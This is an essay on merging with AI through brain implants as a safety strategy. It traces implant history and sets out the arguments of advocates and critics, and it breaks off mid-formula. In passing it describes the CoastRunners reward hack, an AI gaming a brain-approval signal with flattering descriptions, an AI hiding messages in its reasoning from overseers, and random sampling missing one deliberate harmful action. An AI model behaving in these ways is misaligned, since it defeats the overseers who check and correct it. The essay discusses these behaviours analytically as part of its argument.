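# Merging with machines as a way to make AI safe, judged by how implants have spread

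## What implants do and what problem merging is meant to solve

Merging, as a proposal for AI safety, means connecting a person and an AI so closely that the two would act as one agent with shared aims. The connection would run through an implant, a device that a surgeon places in the body to send signals to the nervous system or record from it. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, have both argued that people may need to join with AI in some way like this to stay safe from it. *The Merge*, Vance's magazine profile of the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, describes merging as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one.

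Nobody has merged with an AI in that sense, but surgeons have been putting electrical devices into the human nervous system since 1957, starting with the ear. Hundreds of thousands of people now have one.

### Alignment and oversight

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what the people it acts for intend and value. This is hard because people can only give the system a proxy for what they intend, such as an instruction or a score to maximise, and a capable system may satisfy the proxy in a way its makers never considered.

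In a well-known case from 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers wanted the program to race well, but they rewarded it for points, assuming that learning to score would also teach it to race. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there to hit them. Although its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

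Anyone watching the screen could spot this within seconds. A person who checks what an AI does in this way, and can correct or stop it, is called an overseer. Oversight is easy in the boat game because the overseer understands racing, sees everything the program does and can switch it off. It gets much harder when a system writes more code overnight than a person can read in a month, or works in a science the overseer never studied. Merging is supposed to help either by letting people keep pace with the machine or by making the machine so much a part of them that it has no separate aims to check.

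### Devices that write

Engineers call recording signals from the nervous system "reading" and sending signals into it "writing". Most implants in use today write to the nervous system.

The cochlear implant is the oldest of these implants. In a healthy ear, hair cells in the cochlea, the spiral chamber of the inner ear, turn vibrations into nerve signals. Much severe deafness comes from damage to those cells while the hearing nerve behind them still works, so the implant bypasses the cells and stimulates the nerve. *The evolution of cochlear implant technology and its clinical relevance* (Hainarosie, Zainea and Hainarosie, 2014) lists the parts outside the body as a microphone, a sound processor and a transmitter, which a magnet holds against the scalp. Under the skin are a receiver and a string of electrodes that runs into the cochlea. The processor splits sound into bands of pitch, and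 the implant sends pulses to the electrode that matches each band. The cochlea handles high notes near its entrance and low notes near its tip, so pulses in different places sound higher or lower. *A Five-Decade Text Mining Analysis of Cochlear Implant Research* (Tessler, Gecel and colleagues, 2023) calls the result "a form of hearing", which stops when the wearer takes the processor off.

The first attempt at a hearing implant was almost an accident. In 1957 the Paris ear surgeon Charles Eyriès and the physicist André Djourno used a wire and an electric current to try to revive the facial nerve of a patient whom ear disease had also left deaf. According to Hainarosie and colleagues, the nerve did not recover, but the patient heard sounds. William House, an ear surgeon in Los Angeles, read about the case in a newspaper, and in 1961 he and the neurosurgeon John Doyle put single wires into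 the cochleas of two patients. According to Goins and Mankekar (2024), in *William F. House*, one wire had to be removed after two weeks for fear of infection, and the patients could recognise words only from small fixed sets. Many doctors still doubted that the devices helped until an independent study found benefits in 1977. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved House's single-channel implant in 1984. A year later the Australian company Cochlear was selling a model with 22 electrodes, based on work by Graeme Clark in Melbourne. Such designs soon replaced House's because their users recognised more words.

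Retinal implants do for the eye roughly what cochlear implants do for the ear. The most advanced is PRIMA, for people with geographic atrophy, a late stage of macular degeneration in which the light-sensing cells at the centre of the retina die. *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) describes a silicon chip 2 millimetres square, which a surgeon slides under the dead patch. The patient wears glasses with a camera and carries a processor in a pocket. The glasses project the processed picture onto the chip in near-infrared light, and each of the chip's 378 pixels converts that light into a small current that stimulates the surviving cells next to it. The signal then travels along the optic nerve as usual. The chip needs no wire, and because the glasses are transparent, the patient keeps any remaining natural side vision.

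The PRIMA trial enrolled 38 people with an average age of 79. Of the 32 whom doctors could test after a year, 26 read at least ten more letters on an eye chart with the glasses on. With the glasses off, their eyesight was on average no better than before. The chip alone gives a coarse picture, about 20/417 (20/200 is a common threshold for legal blindness), but participants could see finer detail by zooming the camera in, up to twelve times. Most could read some letters, numbers or words at home, yet a questionnaire about daily life found no change, perhaps because it was not sensitive enough for people who see so little. The study had no comparison group, and the maker, Science Corporation, analysed the data. The company announced in July 2026 that PRIMA was going on sale in Europe. It calls PRIMA a brain-computer interface, which is a loose use of the term, since the chip sits in the eye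 and records nothing.

Deep brain stimulation, used mainly for Parkinson's disease, alters the brain's own activity instead of supplying pictures or sound from outside. In Parkinson's, circuits deep in the brain that help control movement fall into abnormal rhythms. A surgeon passes a thin lead into part of these circuits, often the subthalamic nucleus, and runs a wire under the skin of the neck to a battery-powered pulse generator below the collarbone. The generator sends pulses day and night, typically about 130 a second. All the working parts are inside the body, and a clinician adjusts the strength and rate of the pulses wirelessly. The pulses ease tremor, stiffness and slowness, so the patient regains some control of movement, but the disease continues to advance. Researchers still dispute exactly how the pulses help. Some newer stimulators also record the rhythm near the lead and adjust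 the pulses in response, without anyone approving each change.

### From a brain signal to a cursor

A brain-computer interface, or BCI, records brain activity and turns it into commands or words. Some also send signals into the brain, for example to produce a sense of touch. *A Review of Brain-Computer Interface Technologies* (Wang, Jiang and Li, 2025) divides a BCI into four parts, which acquire the signal, process it, produce an output and give the user feedback. Electrodes on the scalp require no surgery but pick up only a faint signal. For finer detail, surgeons place electrodes in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The long-established Utah array has up to 96 electrodes, according to *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech BCIs, while Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 spread along 64 flexible threads.

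The method relies on a 1982 finding by Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues, recounted in the review *Neuroprosthetics*, that neurons in a monkey's motor cortex respond to the direction in which the animal reaches. If enough of these neurons are within range of an electrode, software can infer the movement from their firing.

*Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* (Singer-Clark, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage for a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He could not use his arms or legs, and few people could understand his speech. Surgeons had put four arrays, with 256 electrodes in all, into a strip of cortex that normally helps move the mouth and face.

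Each electrode measures the voltage around it 30,000 times a second. When a nearby neuron fires, the voltage dips sharply for about a thousandth of a second, which is called a spike. The software filters out slower fluctuations and registers a spike whenever the voltage drops past a threshold, set for each electrode at 4.5 times its typical (root-mean-square) level. It does not identify which neuron fired. Sorting spikes by neuron takes too much computing to keep up with live control, as *Hardware-Software Co-Design for Energy-Efficient Neural Recording in Wireless Implantable BCIs* (2026) explains, and the unsorted counts hold enough information to reconstruct a movement accurately. Every hundredth of a second, the software produces a spike count and the power of the filtered signal for each of 256 electrodes, or 512 numbers in all.

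Next comes the decoder, the software that turns recorded brain activity into a cursor movement, a word or some other output. This one was a single line of arithmetic:

v(t) = α · v(t−1) + (1 − α) · β · D · f(t)

f(t) is the list of 512 numbers, and v(t) is the cursor's velocity, left-right and up-down. D is a table of weights that converts f(t) into a velocity, β sets the overall speed, and α smooths the path. With α at 0.9, a typical setting in the study, nine-tenths of each new velocity carries over from the previous hundredth of a second and one-tenth comes from new brain activity. This keeps the cursor from jittering but makes it lag. After a change of direction, the new signal takes about seven steps to outweigh the old.

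The software sets the weights in D during a practice session. The man watched a ring of eight targets and tried to move towards whichever one lit up, as if with a hand on a mouse. At first the computer moved the cursor for him. The software treated the straight line to the target as his intended direction, and every two or three seconds it recalculated the weights that best fitted his brain activity to that direction. As the fit improved, the computer steered less. He had sole control after 34 seconds and hit his first target unaided at 40 seconds. From then on he watched the cursor and corrected its course himself. A second decoder detected clicks, and in later tests he selected the right target in 1,175 of 1,263 tries.

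Singer-Clark and colleagues describe their decoder as predicting the man's "intended velocity", which is much narrower than the intentions at stake in alignment. The decoder's weights link patterns of firing to a direction on a screen. They don't encode why he wants to go there or whether he would be glad to arrive. The signal also isn't purely about the cursor, since his typical time to reach a target rose from about 3.5 seconds to 4.5 when he spoke while steering. He called the process intuition, saying "I have to use The Force", and often could not name a body part that he was trying to move.

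Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* that the same man went on to use the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, and kept a full-time job. Only the arrays and their wires are inside him. The wires end in metal sockets on his skull, and each day his carers spend about 20 minutes connecting these to a cart of computers. Another decoder, used for speech, estimates which sounds he is trying to make. Language models then choose the most likely words, so part of each sentence comes from the statistics of English. He rated 53% of his everyday sentences as exactly right before any correction.

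Neuralink's implant sits in the skull and sends its data out by radio, so it needs no sockets. It gives people back the use of a computer. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, a Newsweek report from November 2026, that it does not restore movement, sensation or natural speech.

### Restoration and enhancement

All of these devices are for restoration, which means giving back an ability that illness or injury has taken, or supplying one that most people have from birth. The case for merging depends on enhancement, which means giving a healthy person abilities beyond the usual human range, because most of the people who are meant to keep up with AI are not ill.

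Enhancement by implant has hardly begun. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists studies only for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment or severe loss of vision. In November 2026 the company said that the FDA had cleared its first pivotal trial, the large study that normally comes before a request to sell a device. People with ALS may be eligible. Few healthy people elsewhere have received neural implants. Kevin Warwick, a British engineer, had an electrode array put into a nerve in his arm in 2002, and the American neurologist Phil Kennedy had electrodes put into his own healthy brain in 2014.

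The boundary between restoring an ability and enhancing one is somewhat blurred (a camera with twelve-fold zoom can do more than an eye), but it affects whether a device is worth its risks. In the PRIMA trial of a retinal implant, doctors recorded 26 serious complications among 19 of the 38 participants. Most were mild or moderate and cleared up, and the trial's safety board judged that the benefits outweighed the risks for patients who had already lost their central vision. A person with good eyesight would be taking the same risks for a far worse picture than they already have. Noland Arbaugh, who received Neuralink's first implant in January 2024, had used a stick held in his mouth to operate a computer since an accident paralysed him in 2016. Controlling a cursor by thought is a large gain for him, but most people can already control one by hand.

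Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", but the device does much less than that. The surgeon and the robot implanted electrodes and a radio link, and he uses any chatbot through a cursor, as someone with a mouse does. Merging would need implants that do far more, in people who have far less to gain from surgery. Even so, its advocates are proposing a kind of device with a long history, and most of what could go well or badly with it has already happened to someone. That history is a guide to what to expect if people's safety is to depend on joining with AI through implants.

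## The case for merging with AI

People who propose merging expect AI to overtake human intelligence, doubt that anyone can prevent it, and think that an AI that stays separate from people will end up with the upper hand. If they are right, trying to keep control of AI would fail, and people would do better to merge with it. Musk and Altman agree on this much but differ on why merging would help. Musk's main worry is that people are too slow, while Altman's is that people and machines will want the same things.

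### Musk's extra layer of the self

Musk traces his worry to arguments with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. In a December 2026 interview, translated into Chinese in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he recalls telling Page at a birthday party that the future had to include people as well as machine minds. Page called him a speciesist, meaning someone who unfairly favours their own species. Musk says this drove him to start OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Neuralink followed soon after. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI*, he said in 2018 that the company's ultimate goal was to "achieve a long-term symbiosis with artificial intelligence". A year later he said its purpose was to cure important diseases and "ultimately to secure humanity's future as a civilization relative ...".

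Across his interviews, the reasoning comes to four premises:

1. AI will become far more intelligent than people, and nobody can stop this.
2. People cannot keep up because information passes too slowly between their brains and their computers.
3. With a fast enough link, an AI would work as an extra layer of a person's own mind instead of as a separate agent.
4. If everyone who wants such a layer can have one, no separate AI will be in a position to rule.

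If all four hold, the best protection against AI is a brain-computer interface with a very high data rate that almost anyone can get.

In 2019 the claim that AI would outpace people was contentious. Axios noted that many AI researchers rejected Musk's warnings, as they were still struggling to get computers and robots to do some basic tasks. AI has advanced so much since then that few would object on those grounds today, so the case for merging now depends more on its other claims.

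Musk said on a 2024 podcast that a person's average output is "less than one bit per second over the course of a day", according to *Human–AI symbiosis*, a page on Muskwiki, an anonymous website about him. A bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question. On this estimate, a person puts out fewer than 86,400 bits in a day, or less than about four pages of ordinary computer text. The average includes hours of sleep and silence, and people speak and type much faster than that, but the gap between people and machines is still enormous. A machine that sends a terabit (a trillion bits) per second sends as much in one second as a person at one bit per second would send in about 32,000 years. On the same podcast, Musk said an AI would get "bored" waiting and compared the experience to "talking to a tree", Fortune (2024) reports.

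Slow communication is a problem for AI safety because it keeps people from steering the AI. If a machine can take millions of steps in the time a person needs to finish a sentence, the person's wishes reach it too late to affect what it does, however obedient it is. A faster link between brain and machine would at least give people a chance to take part.

The fullest account of what such a link would be like comes from Tim Urban, who writes the illustrated blog Wait But Why. Musk gave Urban access to Neuralink's thinking in 2017, and Urban wrote a 36,400-word article, *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. The device, which Urban calls a wizard hat, would connect much of the brain wirelessly to an AI system tailored to its owner. Passages from the article reproduced on organism.earth, a website that collects texts and quotations, describe language as a kind of compression. A speaker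 loses part of a thought by putting it into words, and the listener loses more by interpreting those words while guessing at the speaker's state of mind. A direct link would do more than speed up typing, because it might carry the thought before anyone has to put it into words.

Futurism's *Here's Everything You Need to Know about Elon Musk's Human/AI Brain Merge* describes the brain as two layers, the limbic system for emotions and long-term memory and the cortex for reasoning and planning, to which AI would add a third. Real brains don't divide so neatly, but this simple picture helps to explain why Musk thinks a much cleverer layer could be safe. He has described the cortex as mostly serving the limbic system. People use reasoning to get food, company and comfort, and the cortex does not normally work against the limbic system. If AI were joined to the cortex as closely as the cortex is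 to the limbic system, it might serve human wants in the same way.

Musk also told Urban that "we already have a digital tertiary layer in a sense", meaning phones, computers and the programs on them. Someone with a phone can answer almost any factual question and talk to people on the other side of the world, and Urban argues that it makes little difference whether these abilities come from inside or outside the skull. On this view people are already cyborgs, but with a poor connection between their brains and their devices. Urban expects the change to be so gradual that nobody will find it shocking, much as people went from early home computers to dating apps in small steps.

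The case for merging has to explain how a faster connection between people and AI would make AI safe. Critics have most to say about this step, because two agents can exchange information very quickly and still want different things. Musk would presumably reply that the cortex and limbic system are also connected parts with different jobs, and that people experience them as one self.

The condition that everyone should have the layer comes from Altman's 2016 interview with Musk. Musk argued that if anyone who wanted to could join with AI, people would collectively be the AI and would not need to fear an AI dictator. Without this condition the proposal looks much worse, because giving the device to only a thousand of the world's eight billion people would replace the danger of rule by machines with the danger of rule by those thousand. So the argument needs implants to spread widely, and quickly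 enough to keep pace with AI. In 2017 Musk predicted that healthy people could be getting implants as computer interfaces within eight to ten years, according to MIT Technology Review, whose writer replied that this was not going to happen. More than nine years later, Neuralink's trials still take only patients.

### Altman's one team

Altman (2017), in an essay that shares the title *The Merge* with Vance's profile, argues that two species will come into conflict if both want something only one can have. He thinks humans and superhuman AI will both want to be the dominant species "on the planet and beyond", and he expects such AI to arrive unless people destroy themselves first. He proposes that both join "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", and calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". In the worse case, humanity turns out to have been a "biological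 bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software) and dies away as a side branch of evolution.

In Altman's argument, merging removes the danger because humans and AI come to share an interest in each other's welfare. The argument does not depend on how quickly brains and computers can exchange data. Someone who could think as fast as an AI might still fight it over something only one of them could have, while even a much slower person could live safely beside an AI that cared about them.

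For the same reason, the argument doesn't require an implant. Altman mentions plugging electrodes into brains as one form of merging, but adds that "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". That seemed odd in 2017 and seems much less odd now. It is also a far looser idea of merging than Musk's, because friends remain separate agents and can come into conflict.

If friendship with an AI counts as merging, then merging is a matter of degree, and Altman thinks it began years ago. He says phones direct what people do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines determine what they think. People are improving the algorithms that change them, and no single person understands how these systems reach their results anymore.

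Altman's examples make it easy to believe that people and software are growing closer, but harder to believe that this will end well. He writes that he became extremely addicted to the internet and had to make a real effort to resist the algorithms' influence. The feeds that captured his attention were built to meet targets set by their creators, which did not include his well-being, so he and the software grew closer without working toward the same goals. Altman seems aware of this problem, since he says that people still have to "figure out what a successful merge looks like" and that they will need worldwide coordination to do it. The essay does not describe a successful merge, so its case that one is desirable is stronger than its case that one is likely.

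The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a similar conclusion earlier and more optimistically. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and its 2024 sequel, he predicts that tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels will connect the cortex to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. Most of a person's thinking would eventually happen outside the body, and by 2045 human intelligence would have grown about a millionfold. Kurzweil regards AI as something people have made to extend their own minds, like writing but more powerful, rather than as a rival species, so he does not offer merging mainly as a defence. He assumes that AI is already an extension of people, which Musk hopes to achieve with a faster link between brain and computer.

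### Smarter researchers and better data

Brain-computer interfaces might also make AI safer in more modest ways. The philosopher Robert Long distinguishes two of these from merging. One is to enhance people's intelligence while keeping them separate from any AI. The other is to collect data from people's brains and use it to align AI systems. Long points out that enhancement and merging would both need devices that write to the brain as well as read from it, whereas data collection needs only reading and might work with sensors outside the skull. Someone who thinks merging is hopeless can therefore still favour either alternative.

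Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known supporter of enhancement. He has long argued that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone, and he doubts that today's researchers can solve alignment in time. He wants governments to halt the development of more capable AI and scientists to use the delay to make some people considerably more intelligent, so that those people might solve alignment. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has compared methods of enhancement and puts more hope in genetics than in implants.

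This safety plan requires much less of the technology than Musk's does. A few hundred enhanced researchers might be enough, so the whole population would not need surgery. Nobody would have to become one agent with a machine, and the researchers could study an AI from the outside, as they do now. But the plan needs a long pause in AI development, and it would backfire if the enhanced people worked on making AI more powerful.

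Implants also have a long way to go before they could make anyone cleverer. In January 2023, 16 researchers and specialists met for two hours to list ways in which neurotechnology might help with alignment. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, the organisers' summary, includes the idea of linking AI researchers' brains so that they could share concepts directly, along with their meaning and context. A commenter on the summary, who links to Benson-Tilsen's blog, guesses that most of the interesting uses would require a great many precise connections, perhaps millions. A reply cites a trend that the number of neurons scientists can record at once doubles about every 7.4 years. Starting from the 1,024 electrodes of Neuralink's implant, and allowing one neuron for each, reaching a million would take ten doublings, or about 74 years. The trend comes mostly from university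 laboratories, and a well-funded company could move faster, but it would have to move much faster to reach a million soon.

The argument for using brain data in alignment starts from the difficulty of telling an AI system what people want. Developers now train AI on what people write, say and choose, which are only the results of their thinking. Long describes several ways to add information about the thinking itself, and credits most of them to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger.

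The simplest approach is to change what a model imitates. Language models learn to predict the next words in a text, but they may do so in quite inhuman ways. If the writer had worn a brain sensor while writing, developers could train the model to predict part of the brain recording along with the words. The hope is that the model would then arrive at the words more as the writer did, and be more likely to act as a person would in situations that its training never covered.

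Brain recordings could also give AI models more detailed feedback. In a common training method, a person picks the better of two answers from a model, but the choice doesn't show how much better it was or why. A recording might show strong approval, faint amusement or slight disgust, and give the model more to learn from. Such recordings could also help with debate, a proposed method of oversight in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.

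The most ambitious version tries to work out people's values. Choices alone are poor evidence, because the same choice can have many motives. Someone who refuses a second slice of cake may dislike the cake, be trying to lose weight or be saving it for a guest. Brain recordings might rule out some of these explanations, even if no part of the brain holds a readable list of values.

For any of this to work, researchers must learn what the signals mean. They might record someone reading jokes, for example, and then look for the same pattern when the person reads a model's answers. Long leaves open whether this would work much better than asking people to rate answers from one to ten. Heart rate and pupil size also give information about reactions and are far easier to measure. Another commenter on the workshop summary suggests that even a crude signal of fear or disgust, taken from many people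 through a headset or smartwatch, could be more trustworthy than the ratings AI systems now give one another's answers. The commenter adds that researchers could test this with existing equipment, which they can't do with merging.

The workshop participants sorted their ideas into six groups: enhancement, extracting human knowledge from brain data, using brain data as a reward signal for AI, studying how people form values, interleaving human and AI thinking (which they called cyborgism), and whole brain emulation (reproducing the working of a brain in a computer). Working groups then ranked the six by feasibility, development time and likely effect on alignment. The ideas they expected to help most were also the least feasible and the slowest to develop, so AI might well overtake people before those ideas were ready.

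Cyborgism, the group of ideas closest to merging, was an exception to this pattern. Participants thought it would be difficult and slow, yet they did not expect it to help much even if it succeeded. One commenter objected that the term also covers cheap, already useful software that helps researchers work with AI. This is a fair point, but it supports better software more than it supports implants. The rankings are the opinions of 16 people after a short discussion, and the organisers ranked the ideas by cost themselves because nobody at the workshop volunteered to do it.

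### Where the advocates stand in 2026

Altman has since co-founded a company, Merge Labs, to pursue the idea. It launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital, the video-game executive Gabe Newell and others. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) lists Altman among the co-founders "in a personal capacity", so OpenAI was investing in a second company of its own chief executive. The other co-founders are the entrepreneurs Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig and the scientists Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman.

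The scientists want to reach far more of the brain than electrodes can, with much less damage. An electrode harms other cells on its way to the neurons it records. According to the discussion under the workshop summary, a Utah array destroys about 200 neurons for each one it records. Ultrasound passes through soft tissue without cutting it. In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, Norman says that it can image large parts of the brain, perhaps all of it, down to a tenth of a millimetre. A cube of cortex that wide still holds a few dozen neurons, so Merge Labs plans to add proteins to the neurons that would change in step with their activity and make that activity easier for ultrasound to detect. Ultrasound can also alter what neurons do, so a later device might write to the brain as well as read from it.

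The company promises only something "much less invasive", although reports often describe this as a brain-computer interface without surgery. According to Core Memory, whose writer introduced Altman to Norman in 2024, an early version might rest on the dura, the membrane that covers the brain. The dura lies under the skull, so a surgeon would still have to open the bone. A device worn outside the head might come later. The neurons would probably have to get their proteins from a gene therapy, and no existing therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. Making enough for one adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is far too expensive for a device for everybody. Blania says the work "will probably take many years".

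Merge Labs will begin with patients, as Neuralink did, but its founders openly intend to go further. Norman believes that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum", so he expects devices that restore lost functions to eventually provide new ones. The argument about two species no longer appears. Blania wants a device that helps people be more imaginative and understand more, and that makes advanced AI "meaningful to us". OpenAI describes a natural way for anyone to interact with AI. These are reasons to want the product, but they don't explain why it would make AI less dangerous. Altman, who once gave such a reason, did not take part in the interview.

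Musk has become more confident that AI will overtake people, and he increasingly doubts that they can stay in charge. *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* (Novak, 2026) reports that he told *The Economist* in July 2026 that AI would exceed human intelligence in five years and that people would not be running the world in ten. *马斯克最新访谈* (赵 [Zhao]), a Chinese report on the same interview, adds that he based this forecast on a comparison with chimpanzees, which nobody imagines in charge. He expects the gap between AI and people to be much wider than the gap between people and chimpanzees. Asked whether he would board a rocket with a 10 to 20% chance of exploding, the range he has given for AI ending humanity, he said he would. He suggested that the leading AI companies meet every week or two to discuss safety and that they check one another's models before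 release.

Musk has also changed his mind about what would count as a good outcome. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes a 2014 message in which he hoped that people were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, a fate Altman also feared three years later. Merging was meant to prevent this future, in which people start the machines and the machines carry on. On 5 October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* reported that he now thought playing this part could amount to success for humanity, if superintelligence went on to spread beyond Earth. He still voiced concern about AI safety.

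Two weeks later Musk told the biographer Walter Isaacson that lasting human control over a far superior intelligence was not realistic. *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a translation published by Huxiu, gives his alternative, which is to build AI that seeks the truth and is curious about the universe. Musk argued that such an AI would find human civilisation interesting and so would want to keep it. He warned in particular against training a model to accept contradictory claims. His example was HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has orders both to deliver its crew and to hide the mission's purpose from them, and kills them to resolve the conflict.

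This is an alignment plan, meaning a plan to give a separate AI good aims, and a faster link between brain and computer has little to do with it. In the December interview that Huxiu translated, Musk said that machine intelligence would exceed all biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, and that even trillions of people could not compete. His favourite vision of the future came from Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, in which people are safe because friendly superintelligent machines look after them and help them to flourish.

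He did keep one role for humanity, as a last line of defence in case the machines fail. Nobody knows how robust digital intelligence will prove to be, he said, and people are at least well adapted to life on Earth. He thought people should keep this role even if technology greatly increases the power of their brains. The need for a backup is a sensible reason to want people around, but it counts against joining them too closely to the machines, because people who did much of their thinking on the machines might fail with them.

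## The case that merging does not make AI safe

Most critics of merging accept that AI may come to far exceed human intelligence, but doubt that joining a person to such a system would make it safe. In 2021 the pseudonymous blogger niplav, who claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment research, gathered objections that had mostly circulated as short posts on Twitter in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*. niplav had first asked on two forums for a written account of how merging would help, but nobody produced one. A reader later pointed to Urban's long article on Neuralink, which niplav answered and still found unconvincing. In *AI as IA*, a philosophical survey of ways to enhance people with AI, Erler and Müller (2025) state Musk's reason for merging in a sentence, but find the details of how it would happen "much less clear".

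### What the person would contribute

niplav tries to fill the gap by asking what the human half of the pair would supply. It might be values, thinking or control over the AI's actions, and each would need something that nobody yet has.

If the person supplies values, the AI describes possible outcomes and the implant measures how much the person likes each one. The AI then looks for the actions most likely to bring about the favourite. The brain signal plays the same role as the score in the boat race, and a capable system could raise it by describing bad outcomes in flattering terms. To do better, engineers would have to find the values themselves in the brain, but niplav doubts that the brain keeps its final aims separate from its habits and its means to those aims. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* proposes training a model on many brain recordings, labelled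 with the traits and values associated with each state. But people would have to write those labels, so the method still depends on their ability to say what they value.

An implant might also let an overseer follow the AI's reasoning as it happens and object to a bad step before the AI acts on it. niplav thinks this could expose an AI that hides messages inside harmless-looking reasoning. It's one of the better ideas for using an implant, but researchers would first have to translate the AI's internal numbers into something a brain can follow, and they could then show that translation on a screen, without an implant.

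If the person supplies thinking, engineers would find the parts of an AI most likely to cause harm and have a human brain do their work. For instance, a person with an implant might make the long-term plans and leave the AI to handle the next few minutes. This requires an AI with separable parts and engineers who know which ones are dangerous. Today's language models have no separate planning unit that a person could replace. Developers train the whole network at once, and whatever planning it does is spread through it.

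The remaining possibility is that the person can overrule the AI at any moment, or that the AI takes its decisions straight from the person's brain. Even this arrangement, which sounds the safest, works only as long as the AI leaves the person in charge.

Musk's comparison with the layers of the brain is meant to make such questions unnecessary. In Urban's telling, a merged person would experience the AI's ideas as their own, and a disagreement with it would feel like an inner debate. niplav finds the comparison imperfect, because the limbic system and the cortex are not rivals with different goals, one far cleverer than the other. They also share a body, and neither can survive without it. An AI linked to a brain might be able to run in a data centre, so it need not depend on the brain's survival. The person's feeling of being one self with the AI is not evidence of the AI's goals.

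### A gain that runs out

According to niplav, most proposals for merging amount to faster communication between people and computers. Someone at a keyboard can probably do everything to a computer that someone with an implant can, from rating a model's answers to inspecting its internal workings, only more slowly. If an implant makes an overseer twice as fast, the advantage is gone once the AI is twice as fast or twice as capable.

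How long a gain lasts is easy to work out if the work of checking an AI grows in step with the AI's output. Take an overseer who can only just keep up today, and an AI whose output doubles every d months. An implant that makes the overseer g times faster then buys T months:

T = d · log₂(g)

If the overseer becomes ten times faster, the AI catches up after its output doubles about 3.3 times, since log₂(10) is about 3.3. If its output doubles every six months, for example, that takes about 20 months. Another tenfold gain would last only another 20 months, and to keep pace for ten years the overseer would have to become about a million times faster. Even if the AI's output took a year to double, the first tenfold gain would last only about 40 months.

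Implants would also improve during that time, but probably not fast enough to matter. If the overseer's speed kept doubling every 7.4 years after the first tenfold jump, as the number of neurons scientists can record does, the 20 months would become a little over 21.

Advocates can more plausibly challenge the assumption that checking has to grow with output. An auditor estimating how often a company's invoices contain mistakes needs about as large a sample from a million invoices as from ten thousand. Some work needs less human attention still, since a program can check a formal proof of any length. These methods weaken the calculation, but they don't need an implant. Sampling is also a poor defence against rare, deliberate harm. Someone who inspects 400 randomly chosen actions out of a million has a 0.04% chance of seeing the single harmful one.

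Researchers who make AI more capable could also use implants to work faster. niplav expects this to cancel out the benefit to safety unless implants make people wiser as well as cleverer. niplav thinks implants could matter a great deal if a company that cared about alignment took a long lead and supplied only safety researchers, but that restriction would break Musk's condition that anyone who wants an implant can have one.

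Enhancement might also come too late. In *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, Carl Shulman (2023) thinks it could help with alignment if many people had it before artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people) arrived, but he expects little from it by then.

Research on implants may still have some value despite these arguments. After collecting the arguments on both sides, niplav rated its expected value for alignment about 1.5 times higher than before, but warned that this number was little more than a guess. niplav still thought other work would do more good, especially interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models.

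### The slower partner

When a person works with an AI that is weaker than they are, improving the AI improves the pair's work. Once the AI is better than the person at most of the work, the person limits how well the pair performs.

Suppose a person and an AI take 100 hours to do a job together, 90 for the AI's part and 10 for the person's. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, its part takes only 54 minutes, but the person's part still takes ten hours. If the AI could also have done the person's part in ten hours before it sped up, it could now do the whole job alone in one hour, about eleven times faster than the pair. An implant that made the person ten times faster would cut the pair's time to just under two hours. But if the AI then became another ten times faster, it would again be about eleven times faster alone than the pair. Computer engineers know this pattern as Amdahl's law,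 under which the part of a job that nobody speeds up limits how fast the whole job can go.

Besides the problem of speed, an AI may come to work with ideas that people don't have. Someone would then have to translate them into human concepts before the person could contribute, and niplav expects this translation to get harder as AI systems become more alien.

In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament open to any mix of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one usually picks a worse move. Chess may be a bad guide to the rest of life, since everyone agrees on what counts as winning. In work where the aim is unclear, a person who knows what people want could remain useful for much longer. But a company under pressure from faster rivals might drop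 that person anyway and accept work that is slightly wrong.

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, builds a similar limit into a formal model. Call the brain's processing capacity Φ_H, and let I_flow be the information that must pass between brain and machine while a person decides whether to consent to something. The amount of processing that can go into genuine consent is then g(Φ_H, I_flow), where g rises with both quantities. The brain can't handle a larger flow than it can process, so I_flow is at most Φ_H. This gives

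g(Φ_H, I_flow) ≤ g(Φ_H, Φ_H)

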